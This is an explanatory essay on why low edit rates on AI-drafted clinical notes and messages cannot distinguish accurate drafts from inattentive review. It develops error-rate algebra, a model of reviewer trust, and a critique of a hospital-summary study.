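# Why low edit rates on AI drafts cannot distinguish accurate drafts from inattentive review

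## What edit rates measure and what they are taken to show

Large language models now draft documents that a professional has to check before anyone relies on them, such as a doctor's note of a visit or a nurse's reply to a patient's question. The *edit rate* is the share of these drafts that the professional changes at all before signing or sending. Organisations can easily calculate it from text they already store, and they often take a low rate as a sign that the drafts are good.

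Two hypothetical clinics each edit 4% of their AI drafts. At the first, doctors check every draft against their memory of the visit and correct mistakes in four of every 100. The other 96 are accurate. At the second, doctors scroll to the bottom and sign, fixing only what they happen to notice, such as a misspelt name. Wrong doses and missing symptoms go into the record uncorrected. Nobody could tell the two clinics apart from their edit rates alone. Counting more drafts wouldn't help, because it would only make each clinic's 4% figure more precise.

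### From source material to signature

An AI system drafts a document from source material, such as the recording of a consultation, the notes that staff wrote during a hospital stay, or a patient's message and her chart. The *reviewer*, the professional responsible for the final document, reads the draft, edits it or leaves it alone, and then signs or sends it. A colleague may then read the history before the next appointment, or the patient may follow the advice.

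Visit notes are probably the most familiar case. An *ambient scribe* records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note from it. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital system where clinicians choose which drafted sections to insert (the history, the physical exam, the results, the assessment and plan), then edit and sign the note. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for replying to patients. The clinician sees the patient's message with a draft beneath it, and either uses the draft, with or without changes, or writes a reply from scratch. For discharge summaries, the test case in *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), the model works from the notes that staff made before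 the patient went home.

The same routine exists outside medicine. Programmers read an AI assistant's proposed code before merging it into a product, and teachers check AI-written test questions and their answer key before students take the test.

How well the reviewer knows the source material differs a good deal between these settings. A doctor remembers a visit she conducted this morning, but a discharge summary she signs may cover days when colleagues were on duty, and to check it properly she would have to read their notes.

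The computer mostly stores two texts, the draft and the signed version, and keeps almost no record of the reading in between. Some systems log how long a window stayed open, but a doctor can leave a note open while she takes a phone call. So a draft may be unchanged because the doctor read it carefully and found nothing to fix, or because she didn't read it.

An edit rate computed only over the drafts that clinicians used leaves out the ones they discarded. If a doctor ignores a bad draft and writes her own reply, the bad draft isn't counted, which makes the rate lower. The same happens when a clinician never inserts a drafted section into the note. Comparing two edit rates therefore requires knowing which drafts each one counts.

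### Errors, omissions and the standard behind them

An *error* here is something wrong or missing in a document that matters to the people who will use it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) list examples from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, including a draft that told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. They use *hallucination* only for information that nobody discussed and the AI system made up. A draft can also misattribute something that was said, for example by listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own.

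An *omission* is an error in which the draft leaves out something from the visit. In one of their examples, the clinician talked about a CT scan and the draft did not mention it. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to catch because there is no wrong word on the page. She has to remember the visit to notice what is missing, since the text usually reads well without it. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, makes the related point that AI-drafted notes read fluently but can contain omissions and hallucinations serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

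A summary has to leave most things out, so calling a gap an error requires a *reference standard*, the source or judgement used to decide whether a statement is right or wrong. One such standard is a recording of the visit, which can show that the doctor said 15 mg where the draft has 50 mg. Another is an expert's note. For *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, an evaluation of one vendor's scribe, physicians wrote their own "gold" notes of recorded visits so that evaluators could score them alongside the AI system's notes. Taylor and colleagues relied on each physician's own judgement, asking whether the draft left out something the physician would have included if they had written the note. These standards may disagree, because a recording shows which dose the doctor named but not whether that dose was right for the patient.

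A *retained error* is an error in the draft that is still in the document after review. Suppose the aspirin instruction reaches two doctors. One deletes it. The other shortens a sentence two lines above it and signs. Both drafts count as edited, and only one of the two notes is now correct. (A change of wording, length or tone that corrects no error is a *stylistic edit*, and the second doctor made one.)

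*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. For example, a doctor who normally compares medication lists with the chart may see a tidy list in the draft, assume the system took it from the chart, and sign the note without noticing a wrong dose. Tiredness or a full waiting room can lead a doctor to miss the same error, and the edit log will look identical in each case.

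### Ways of counting edits

The simplest measure is the share of drafts that reviewers leave unedited, which is 100% minus the edit rate. At both invented clinics, this share is 96%. A draft counts as edited whether the reviewer deleted a comma or rewrote the treatment plan.

Other measures quantify how much of the text changed. A program compares the draft with the final version and counts the words or characters that the reviewer inserted, deleted or replaced. The *edit distance* is the smallest number of these changes needed to turn one text into the other. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* that edit distance and message length are common metrics for AI-drafted replies to patients.

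The share of words changed depends on which word count is the denominator. In the Davis pilot, the vendor divided the number of word-level edits by the number of words in the final note. Taken literally, that formula can exceed 100%. If a doctor cuts a 300-word draft to 100 words and changes nothing else, dividing the 200 deletions by the 100 words in the final note gives 200%. Dividing by the length of the draft would give 67%.

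A bigger problem with counting words is that the number of words changed has little to do with how much the change matters. The table uses four examples from the coding scheme in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Keppra is an anti-seizure drug, and BID means twice a day.

| Draft | Signed version | Words inserted or replaced | What changed |
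|---|---|---|---|
| Keppra one pump BID | Keppra 500 mg BID | 2 | The dose |
| due to | likely due to | 1 | How sure the doctor is |
| right arm | R arm | 1 | An abbreviation |
| (nothing) | It was a pleasure to see Ms. [name] | 8 | A courtesy |

By word count, the courtesy is four times as large an edit as the dose.

Measures of *change in meaning* try to avoid this problem by comparing what the final version means with what the draft meant. A semantic distance typically turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how far apart the lists are. A clinical distance compares the medical content specifically. Jeong and colleagues, several of whom work for the scribe vendor Abridge, describe earlier uses of lexical, semantic and clinical distances as coarse proxies, because a distance gives the size of a change but not its nature. Guo and colleagues, in their study of what clinicians edit,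 similarly criticize text-similarity scores for giving one figure for a whole note without showing what the clinician changed.

Sorting edits by hand gives a better measure, but studies can differ on which edits are stylistic and which are substantive. *Editing with AI* (2025) divides doctors' changes to AI answers into corrections of wrong or ambiguous content, deletions of redundant detail, additions of missing information, and rewording. Guo and colleagues classify "likely due to" as language and style, while Jeong and colleagues count a change in the stated level of confidence as a clinical edit. A doctor who adds "likely" to an unconfirmed diagnosis has therefore made a stylistic change in one study and a clinical change in the other, and both classifications seem reasonable.

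Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, measure something that is easy to confuse with an edit rate. They start from a reply that a clinician wrote without the draft, and compare the draft with it sentence by sentence. Content in the draft that the clinician's reply also contains is a match. Whatever the draft lacks is an expected addition, and whatever it has to spare is an expected deletion. Precision is the share of the draft that could stay, recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers, and the score is their harmonic mean:

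$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the clinician wrote five sentences, the draft has eight, and four of them match, then precision is 0.5, recall is 0.8 and the score is about 0.62. The score reflects the edits a clinician would have to make to turn the draft into her own reply. A hurried reviewer can bring an observed edit rate down to zero by not reading the drafts, but she can't improve this score by doing so.

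### What people infer from the number

People draw three conclusions from edit rates. The first is that the AI system must be accurate, because reviewers change little in its drafts. The second is that reviewers must be paying attention, because they still make some changes. The third, which matters most to a patient, is that a professional reviewed the draft and the signed record is correct.

A falling edit rate can reflect better drafts or less reading by reviewers. Both interpretations can appear in the same project. Taylor and colleagues use the percentage of each note that physicians edited as a secondary indicator of note quality, and they also propose monitoring trends in heavily edited and unedited notes for early signs that physicians' vigilance is changing. Each use is reasonable by itself, but if the share of unedited notes rises, the hospital will need other information to tell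 whether the drafts have improved or physicians have become less vigilant.

Psychologists ran into this problem with personality tests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how to defend a test of a quality that has no agreed measure, such as proneness to anxiety. They called such a quality a *construct*, and *construct validity* is the degree to which a test reflects what people say it measures. In their example, scores on a test X correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation itself needs no defence, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety does, because X might measure academic ambition instead. Choosing between these interpretations requires facts on which they disagree. If X turns out to be unrelated to students' vocational aims or social class, the ambition interpretation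 becomes hard to defend.

Like the bare correlation, the 4% edit rate at each of the invented clinics is a fact. "Our drafts are accurate" is one interpretation of it, and "our doctors don't read them" is a rival. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They wanted separate evidence for each type of inference, so a hospital that has shown that its edit rate follows draft quality must still show that it follows how attentively doctors review the drafts.

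In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick uses "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour or performance, including that of groups and institutions, so his theory covers edit rates as well as psychological tests. He holds that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score. He also names two ways a score can go wrong, and both apply to edit rates. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the measure is too narrow and leaves out part of what it should cover. As a measure of draft accuracy, an edit rate leaves out every error that no reviewer noticed. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something other than what is being measured affects the score. Edit rates are affected by changes to abbreviations and courtesies, by changes that clinicians make to satisfy billing rules, and by what Jeong and colleagues call *ungrounded* edits, in which the clinician adds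 information the AI system had no access to, such as a lab result that arrived later. An ungrounded edit counts even if the draft was faithful to everything in its source material.

Each of the three inferences can be tested. If the edit rate reflects draft accuracy, it should rise when the same reviewers are given worse drafts. If it reflects attention, it should fall when reviewers are given the same drafts and half the time. Both could easily be true at once, so a change in the rate would have at least two possible causes, and the rate alone would not be enough to tell which was responsible.

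Of the inferences drawn from a low edit rate, the one that the final document is correct needs the most support. The number of errors left in the record depends on how many the drafts contained and what share of them the reviewers caught, and an edit rate measures neither separately. The providers in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* set a similar condition when they called their scribe safe, which was that someone must examine each note before submission. An unedited note is weak evidence that anyone did. Finding out whether documents with few edits are correct requires comparing a sample of signed ones with the recording, the chart or another reference standard.

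## Why one edit count is compatible with many error rates

Let $q$ be the *draft error rate*, the share of drafts that contain at least one error that matters before anyone reviews them. Let $d$ be the *detection rate*, the share of those erroneous drafts whose error the reviewer finds and corrects. Multiplying the two gives the *corrective edit rate* $e$, the share of all drafts in which the reviewer corrects an error:

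$$e = q \times d$$

The other erroneous drafts keep their errors. As a share of all drafts, these retained errors come to

$$q \times (1 - d) = q - e$$

If 10% of drafts contain an error and reviewers correct 70% of those drafts, they correct 7% of all drafts and leave an error in 3%.

Both equations follow from the definitions, so they hold for careful and careless reviewers alike. Their main simplification is that each draft has at most one error. If a doctor fixes a wrong dose in a note but overlooks a missing symptom, the doctor has corrected the draft and also left an error in it. Handling such notes requires counting errors instead of drafts.

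A reviewer can notice an error without it counting towards $d$. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts saw an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They agreed less with planted errors than with correct ratings, but revised their own ratings about as often in both cases (21% and 17%).

### Two teams that each correct 40 drafts in 1,000

Team A has a good AI system and attentive reviewers. Out of 1,000 drafts, 50 (5%) contain errors. The reviewers correct 40 of these (80%) and miss 10.

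Team B has a poor AI system and reviewers who skim. Out of 1,000 drafts, 400 (40%) contain errors. The reviewers catch 10% of these, so they correct 40 and leave 360 wrong.

Both teams have a corrective edit rate of 4%, but team B signs 36 times as many wrong documents. Each team has 960 documents that the reviewer did not correct. About 1.0% of team A's are wrong, compared with 37.5% of team B's.

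Many other teams would produce the same count. For any detection rate from 4% to 100%, there is a draft error rate that leads to exactly 40 corrections:

| Detection rate | Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Corrected | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 80% (team A) | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 10% (team B) | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| 4% | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |

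This is one equation with two unknowns. Economists call it an *identification* problem, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind wouldn't determine the quantity of interest.

In *KnowBench* (2026), the scribe company Knowtex evaluates its own system. Its headline result is that clinicians signed 97.99% of the drafted content without a content edit, over more than a million encounters. This is a share of content rather than of drafts. Even at that scale, the same figure would result if clinicians caught nearly every error in very good drafts or a small fraction of the errors in much worse ones.

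Software engineers have the same difficulty with bug counts. In *Predicting Software Defects in Varying Development Lifecycles using Bayesian Nets*, Fenton, Neil and colleagues treat each defect in a program as a separate trial in which testers either find it or miss it. The number of defects found then follows a binomial distribution, whose average is the number of defects present times the probability of finding one, the same product as $q \times d$. They ask what a project manager should conclude when testing finds few defects, since the testing may have been poor or the programmers may have done an outstanding job.

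Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe a commercial system with hundreds of modules and fault counts for each one from before and after release. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later showed almost no faults in operation, so a manager who used the early counts to find the bad modules would have picked the wrong ones. Fenton and Neil suggest that testers may not have tested the apparently clean modules properly, whereas testing had removed the faults from the others. They had no data on testing effort, so they couldn't confirm this. If AI drafts behaved the same way, the documents with the fewest edits would be the ones that most needed another review.

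### Edits that correct no error

An edit log doesn't usually record $e$. It records the edit rate $E$, which includes stylistic edits. Suppose that reviewers make stylistic edits in a share $s$ of drafts, and that they do so independently of whether they correct an error. A draft then stays unchanged only if the reviewer neither corrects it nor restyles it, which gives

$$E = 1 - (1 - qd)(1 - s)$$

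The observed edit rate now depends on three unknowns. If teams A and B both restyle 10% of their drafts, both have an edit rate of 13.6%. If they restyle 20%, both rates rise to 23.2%, although neither team has corrected any more errors.

The edits may include no corrections. Team C has the same poor AI system as team B, with errors in 40% of drafts, and its reviewers detect none of them but tidy the wording of 4% of drafts. Out of 1,000 drafts, team C edits 40, the same number as teams A and B if those two make no stylistic edits. All 400 drafts with errors remain uncorrected. About 16 of them are among the 40 edited drafts, so an edited draft from team C is as likely to contain errors as an unedited one.

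The size of $s$ in practice is hard to estimate. When Guo and colleagues coded 713 edits to AI-drafted notes, they found changes of terminology in 11.6% and changes of language or style in 7.2%, compared with 40.0% for orders, tests and procedures alone. This suggests that clinicians mostly edit for content. But these are shares of edits, from a sample that included only edited notes, so they don't show what share of all drafts clinicians restyle. A change of content also may not correct an error, since a doctor might just add a detail she likes to have in her notes. The edited share also depends on whether formatting edits count. In *KnowBench*, including them lowers the share of content accepted unchanged from 97.99% to 95.7%, which more than doubles the edited share.

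Jeong and colleagues separate *global* edits, which most clinicians would make given the same draft and hospital notes, from *personal* edits, which depend on one clinician's preferences. Discarding the personal edits should bring $E$ closer to $e$, but it can't separate $q$ from $d$, because an error the reviewer missed produces no edit to classify.

The formula assumes independence for convenience. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) grouped 207 clinicians by how they edited drafts and found 175 moderate editors and 28 who changed far more, probably by restructuring whole drafts. Someone who restructures a draft has presumably read it closely, so stylistic edits and corrections may tend to occur in the same documents. Without independence, $E$ can range from the larger of $e$ and $s$ to their sum. With $e$ at 4% and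 $s$ at 10%, $E$ is between 10% and 14%, which includes the formula's 13.6%. Dropping the assumption makes teams A and B no easier to tell apart.

It may help to think of the reviewer as a medical test for errors, with an edit as a positive result. If there are no stylistic edits, $d$ is the test's *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that it detects. Stylistic edits to correct drafts are false positives, which lower its *specificity*, the share of healthy people who test negative. As *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) explains, epidemiologists can work back from test results to the true prevalence of a disease when they know both properties of the test. Solving the equation for $E$ does the same for drafts:

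$$q = \frac{E - s}{d\,(1 - s)}$$

With $E$ at 13.6% and $s$ at 10%, a detection rate $d$ of 80% gives a draft error rate $q$ of 5%, and a detection rate of 10% gives 40%. A hospital that knew $d$ and $s$ could calculate $q$ from its edit log. To learn $d$, it would need drafts with known errors, such as errors it had planted. If $d$ is zero, as at team C, edits carry no information about errors, and the formula for $q$ divides by zero.

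### How many errors could remain

Even when $q$ and $d$ are unknown, the corrective edit rate $e$ limits the possible share of retained errors. The share of drafts that were wrong, $q$, must be at least $e$, because reviewers corrected that many, and can be at most 1. Retained errors are $q - e$, so they lie between 0 and $1 - e$. Up to 96% of documents could still contain an error when $e$ is 4%, and up to 99% when $e$ is 1%. Without further assumptions, a lower corrective edit rate permits slightly more retained errors.

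Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, faced a similar range of possible infection rates early in the pandemic. Confirmed cases gave them a lower limit, since a positive test almost always meant a real infection. The upper limit was harder to set because most people were untested and some infected people tested negative. In Illinois, where about 0.5% of the population had been tested by 6 April 2020, the data alone left a range more than 99 percentage points wide. Assuming that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, and that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong, they narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 51.7%. They considered a wide range based on credible assumptions more informative than a single estimate based on unjustifiable ones.

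For AI drafts, the assumption that narrows the range is a minimum detection rate. If reviewers correct at least a share $d_{\min}$ of the erroneous drafts, then $q$ is at most $e / d_{\min}$, and

$$\text{retained errors} \leq \frac{e\,(1 - d_{\min})}{d_{\min}}$$

If the edit rate $e$ is 4% and reviewers catch at least 80% of the wrong drafts, at most 1% of documents contain a retained error. That limit rises to 4% if they catch at least 50%, 12% if they catch at least 25%, and 36% if they catch at least 10%. Reviewers who catch at least half of the wrong drafts therefore leave no more errors than they correct. If the assumed minimum catch rate is no higher than $e$, the limit is $1 - e$, the same as with no assumption.

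A hospital that can't separate corrections from stylistic edits can use $E$ in place of $e$. The limit is still valid but looser, because corrections are only some of the edits. With an edit rate of 13.6% and a minimum detection rate of 80%, the limit is 3.4%.

For any fixed minimum detection rate, the largest possible number of retained errors is proportional to $e$, so the limit for a hospital with a corrective edit rate of 1% is a quarter of the limit for one at 4%. If managers have good reason to believe that their doctors catch at least 80% of wrong drafts, they can take some comfort from a low edit rate. But they need other evidence for that belief, because the edit rate is equally consistent with a much lower $d$.

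Doctors know they are responsible for what they sign, so on most teams their detection rate is probably well above zero. That assumption doesn't limit the error rate very much. If doctors detect at least 20% of errors and $e$ is 4%, up to 16% of documents could still be wrong after review. The minimum also has to hold for the errors that matter most. Doctors may catch nearly every misspelt name but far fewer omissions, and a detection rate measured mainly on names would then give an upper limit that is much too low for omissions.

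### When the edit rate falls

Suppose a hospital's corrective edit rate falls from 8% to 4% over a year. At the start, 10% of drafts were wrong and reviewers caught 80% of those. At least three different histories lead to the same fall:

| | Draft error rate | Detection rate | Corrective edit rate | Retained errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| Better drafts | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |
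| Less careful review | 10% | 40% | 4% | 6% |
| Better drafts and less careful review | 8% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

In the last row, the vendor can truthfully say that its drafts have improved, even though the hospital's records now contain twice as many errors as before.

A rising rate is just as hard to interpret. If the reviewers in the third row went back to catching 80% of wrong drafts, their corrective edit rate would double from 4% to 8%. A manager might complain to the vendor, even though retained errors would have fallen from 6% to 2%.

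The change in $e$ is the change in $q$ multiplied by the change in $d$, so we can read a falling edit rate as improvement in the drafts only if we assume that reviewers are as careful as before. That assumption seems doubtful when the drafts really are improving, because a doctor who has read 200 accurate drafts in a row has some reason to read the next one faster.

### When attention depends on trust

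Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a single-author preprint from October, offers a model of how much checking a reviewer does and how this depends on her beliefs about the drafts. The reviewer reads for $V$ minutes. If the draft contains an error, the time she needs to find it is random and exponentially distributed, with an average of $\kappa$ minutes. Her detection rate is then

$$d = 1 - \exp(-V/\kappa)$$

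Lijo took this curve from naval search theory, where it describes a steady search by someone with no idea where the target is. A reviewer finds fewer new errors with each additional minute of reading. With $\kappa$ at 5 minutes, they find 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10, and 95% in 15.

Correcting an error that she has found takes $R$ minutes. An error that she misses costs $c$ minutes later on, perhaps of somebody else's time. The reviewer chooses how long to read so as to minimise the total expected minutes, including the later ones. At the very beginning, each minute of reading has a chance of $1/\kappa$ of finding an error if there is one, and finding it saves $c - R$ minutes. So reading is worthwhile only if she believes that the share of wrong drafts is above

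$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

Lijo uses $\kappa = 5$, $R = 10$ and $c = 600$, so a missed error takes ten hours to undo. The threshold $q^{\dagger}$ is then 5/590, or about 0.85%.

Proposition 2 of the paper concerns a *calibrated* reviewer, one who knows the true draft error rate $q$. When $q$ is above the threshold $q^{\dagger}$, she reads for $\kappa \ln(q/q^{\dagger})$ minutes, and the error rate after review is exactly $q^{\dagger}$. If 10% of drafts are wrong, she reads for 12.3 minutes and corrects 9.2%. If the AI system improves and only 5% are wrong, she reads for 8.9 minutes and corrects 4.2%. In both cases 0.85% of documents keep an error. If every reviewer were like this, edit rates, excluding stylistic edits, would be an excellent measure of draft quality, and anyone could calculate $q$ by adding 0.85 points. Once $q$ falls below 0.85%, she stops reading and makes no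 corrections, so every error in the drafts remains.

Proposition 3 concerns a reviewer who trusts the drafts too much. She believes the error rate is $q/m$ when it is really $q$. If she checks at all, she reads for $\kappa \ln m$ fewer minutes than a calibrated reviewer and leaves $m$ times as many errors in the drafts. The next table applies Lijo's formulas to drafts when 10% of them are wrong.

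| Error rate the reviewer believes | Minutes of reading | Drafts corrected | Errors retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 12.3 | 9.2% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 1.5% | 8.5% |
| 0.8% | 0 | 0% | 10% |

The drafts are equally bad in every row. If a hospital's doctors gradually moved down the table, its edit rate would fall to zero as its records got worse.

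The reviewer in the third row, who over-trusts fivefold, corrects about 5.8% of drafts. So does a calibrated reviewer at another hospital, where 6.6% of drafts are wrong. But the over-trusting reviewer leaves errors in 4.2% of documents, compared with 0.85% for the calibrated one.

Their reading times do differ, at 4.3 and 10.3 minutes. A hospital could record reading time, but it couldn't tell whether a given time was too short without already knowing $q$. A calibrated reviewer also reads less when the drafts improve, and 4.3 minutes is exactly right when 2% of drafts are wrong.

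Over-trust also makes a reviewer look more productive. By Lijo's formulas, the reviewer who over-trusts fivefold spends about 8 minutes less on each draft than a calibrated reviewer. But when the time later lost to the errors she missed is included, each draft takes about 12 minutes more in total.

A rational reviewer with accurate beliefs about an AI system may still check its work less than the institution would like. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to verify the result. This can happen in the model because the worker bears the effort of verifying, while much of the damage from a failure may fall on the institution.

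The same thing can happen in Lijo's model, where reading time depends on the believed error rate $\hat{q}$ and the stakes $c - R$ only through their product. Take a calibrated reviewer who knows that 10% of drafts are wrong but weighs a missed error at 128 minutes instead of 600, because someone else will have to deal with it. Like the over-trusting reviewer, she reads for 4.3 minutes, corrects 5.8% of drafts and leaves errors in 4.2%. Telling the over-trusting reviewer the true error rate would make her read for longer, but the calibrated reviewer already knows it, so the hospital would have to change her incentives or give her more time.

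In Huang and colleagues' model, behaviour can also change abruptly. Workers do the task themselves, hand it over and verify the result, or hand it over without verifying, and a small difference in how well they find errors can switch them between these options. A tight time limit can lead workers who are poor at verifying to accept the AI system's output unchecked. A better AI system can have the same effect and so make their work worse. Edits could therefore drop suddenly after a schedule change even if the drafts stay the same.

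They also illustrate how one might estimate the model's quantities from real data, using chest X-rays. For one clinician and 38 cases, the calculation gives a detection probability of about 9%, close to team B's. This estimate is weak evidence because the clinician got 15 cases right with the AI system's help, while the system alone got 14. If the clinician had got one more case right, the estimate would have doubled. They present the exercise as a demonstration of method and don't claim to have validated the model.

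### Assumptions and failures of the checking model

Lijo's exact results depend on several assumptions. Each draft has at most one error that matters, and a corrected draft is sound. The reviewer never mistakes a correct statement for an error, so she spends no time "correcting" one. She gives full weight to later losses, even when others bear them. She decides in advance how long to read, then reads the whole draft instead of stopping at the first problem.

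Some of the results depend on these assumptions. When Lijo replaced the exponential curve with Weibull curves, in which the chance of finding an error in the next minute can rise or fall as the reader goes on, the logarithmic formula for reading time failed and the calibrated reviewer's retained error rate was no longer constant. If the reviewer stops at the first error she finds, her retained error rate is 0.84% when 2% of drafts are wrong, 0.77% when 10% are, and 0.60% when 30% are. Strangely, worse drafts would then lead to slightly cleaner documents.

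The direction of over-trust's effect is more robust. Lijo proves that, for any detection curve and with the other assumptions unchanged, a reviewer who believes the drafts are better spends no more time on them and leaves in at least as many errors. In 11 of 12 comparisons using Weibull curves, over-trust made the reviewer work faster and leave in more errors. It made no difference in the other.

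An exponential search also never finishes, because there is always some chance that the error is still there. But real documents are finite, and a doctor can compare every line of a short medication list with the chart. No wrong dose should remain after that, so a floor of 0.85% makes little sense. The AI reviewers in Lijo's own experiment had only nine lines to look up, and most checked either all of them or none.

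The 5 minutes and the 600 are also illustrative rather than measured, and other values give different answers. Omissions probably take longer to find than wrong words. If the average search took 20 minutes, the threshold would be 3.4%, and even a calibrated reviewer would leave omissions in 3.4% of documents. According to Lijo, nobody has yet tested the prediction that a calibrated reviewer's retained errors stay constant as drafts improve.

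The argument about teams A, B and C needs only the definitions of $q$, $d$ and $s$, so none of this affects it. The checking model matters for the minimum detection rate on which any reassurance depends. If a hospital establishes in the first month that its doctors catch at least 80% of wrong drafts, it can calculate an upper limit on retained errors for that month. A year later, after the same doctors have signed thousands of drafts and come to trust the system, they may catch fewer than 80%, and the limit would then be too low.

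## Experiments that compare edits with the errors left behind

In an experiment, researchers can measure what an edit log leaves out. They give reviewers drafts, record the changes, and ask other people to judge the finished documents. If the researchers know which drafts contain errors, they can also check which errors remain.

### Hospital summaries with fewer edits and more confabulations

The *hospital course* is the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened between admission and discharge. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-drafted hospital courses with those the patients' own clinicians wrote. The study used 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023 at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. A tool inside the hospital's records software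 produced the AI drafts using 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Ten volunteer residents (doctors in specialist training) edited the texts without being told who or what had written them. They had 10 minutes to read a patient's chart and then 3 minutes to improve each text towards a four-part standard: complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations. A *confabulation* here is any inaccurate or made-up statement. The residents changed a smaller share of the AI drafts:

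| Average per text | AI drafts | Clinicians' texts |
|---|---|---|
| Length before editing | 282 words | 226 words |
| Share of characters changed | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters changed | 617 | 782 |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |
| Change in meaning | 2.4% | 4.9% |

Eight senior physicians who were new to the project then compared the edited versions in pairs, again without being told the source. Two of them rated each pair, which gave 200 comparisons on each part of the standard. A version rated slightly better scored 5 points, and one rated significantly better scored 10. In the next table, positive numbers favour the edited AI drafts.

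| Part of the standard | Average score | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | +3.00 | Yes |
| Cohesive | +0.70 | No |
| Concise | −1.02 | No |
| Free of confabulations | −0.98 | Yes |
| Sum of the four | +1.70 | No |

The raters judged that the texts that needed less editing ended up with more confabulations. The difference was small. The raters saw no difference in 129 of the 200 comparisons, preferred the clinicians' version for confabulations in 52, and preferred the AI version in 19. Nine of the 52 ratings were "significantly better", and the reported average implies that three of the 19 were.

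Small and colleagues reasonably take the lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were of higher quality. The same residents edited both kinds of text, were given the same three minutes and the same standard, and were not told which was which. It is therefore hard to attribute the whole difference to careless reading of AI text, an explanation that a hospital with only an edit log could not rule out. The residents also added far more to the clinicians' texts than to the AI drafts while removing similar amounts from both, as would be expected if the clinicians had left out more. The raters did find the edited AI versions more complete. The sum of the four scores did not differ significantly, so the residents may have reached similar overall quality with less rewriting.

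That argument works for completeness but not for accuracy, where the edits and the ratings disagree. Summing the scores with equal weight hides this disagreement, because the 3.00 points gained on completeness more than cancel the 0.98 lost on confabulations. But extra detail in a summary does not make up for a false statement that a family doctor acts on.

Small and colleagues also argue that most of the confabulations were minor, since 43 of the 52 ratings that favoured the clinicians were "slightly better". But these ratings compared two texts and did not measure the danger of any one statement. Two summaries that differ only by a single wrong dose might well get that rating. The raters did say in discussion that many confabulations came from awkward language or events in the wrong order, which supports the argument that most were minor. Nobody in the study assessed how much harm the confabulations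 could do.

The residents may have detected errors at different rates in the AI drafts and the clinicians' texts, even though they had three minutes for each text. The AI drafts were longer, so the residents had about 0.64 seconds per word for them and 0.80 for the clinicians' texts. The type of error probably matters more. A resident who has just read the chart may notice that the summary doesn't mention an operation, but she may have to go back to the notes for the third day to notice that a plausible sentence about that day is false, and three minutes leaves little time to do that.

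The difference in editing also depends partly on the denominator. Small and colleagues divided the number of changed characters by the length of the original or the edited version, whichever was longer, so the same amount of editing produces a lower percentage in a longer draft. By raw count, residents changed 21% fewer characters in the AI drafts on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.63).

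The raters saw only the edited versions, and nobody counted the confabulations before the residents edited the drafts. The AI drafts may have started with more of them, the residents may have missed a larger share, or both. Small and colleagues list automation bias, the prompt, the way the tool processed the notes, and the study design as possible explanations. Automation bias could explain the result only if the residents recognised the AI drafts, which they may have done from the style.

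Some of the confabulations probably came from a technical limit that newer models don't have. GPT-4 could not process the notes from a whole hospital stay at once, so the tool summarised each note, combined these into daily summaries, and wrote the hospital course from those. This often scrambled the order of events. The vendor has since added citations that link statements in a draft to the notes behind them. The three-minute limit may also have been too strict, as Small and colleagues acknowledge, and more errors may have gone uncorrected than would under ordinary conditions. The −0.98 is therefore a poor guide to how many confabulations a current system would leave in a summary.

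They suggest that other hospitals could use their editing figures as a benchmark, but add that nobody has yet established what amount of editing is clinically significant. A benchmark of 31.5% would be hard to interpret on a ward because it comes from residents whose whole task was to improve the text, whereas a doctor at the end of a shift can sign a draft unchanged.

### Patient messages that physicians edited without correcting

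Nobody had a list of the errors in the hospital summary drafts, but Biro and colleagues had one for the drafts in their simulation of patient messaging, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* both report the simulation's results.

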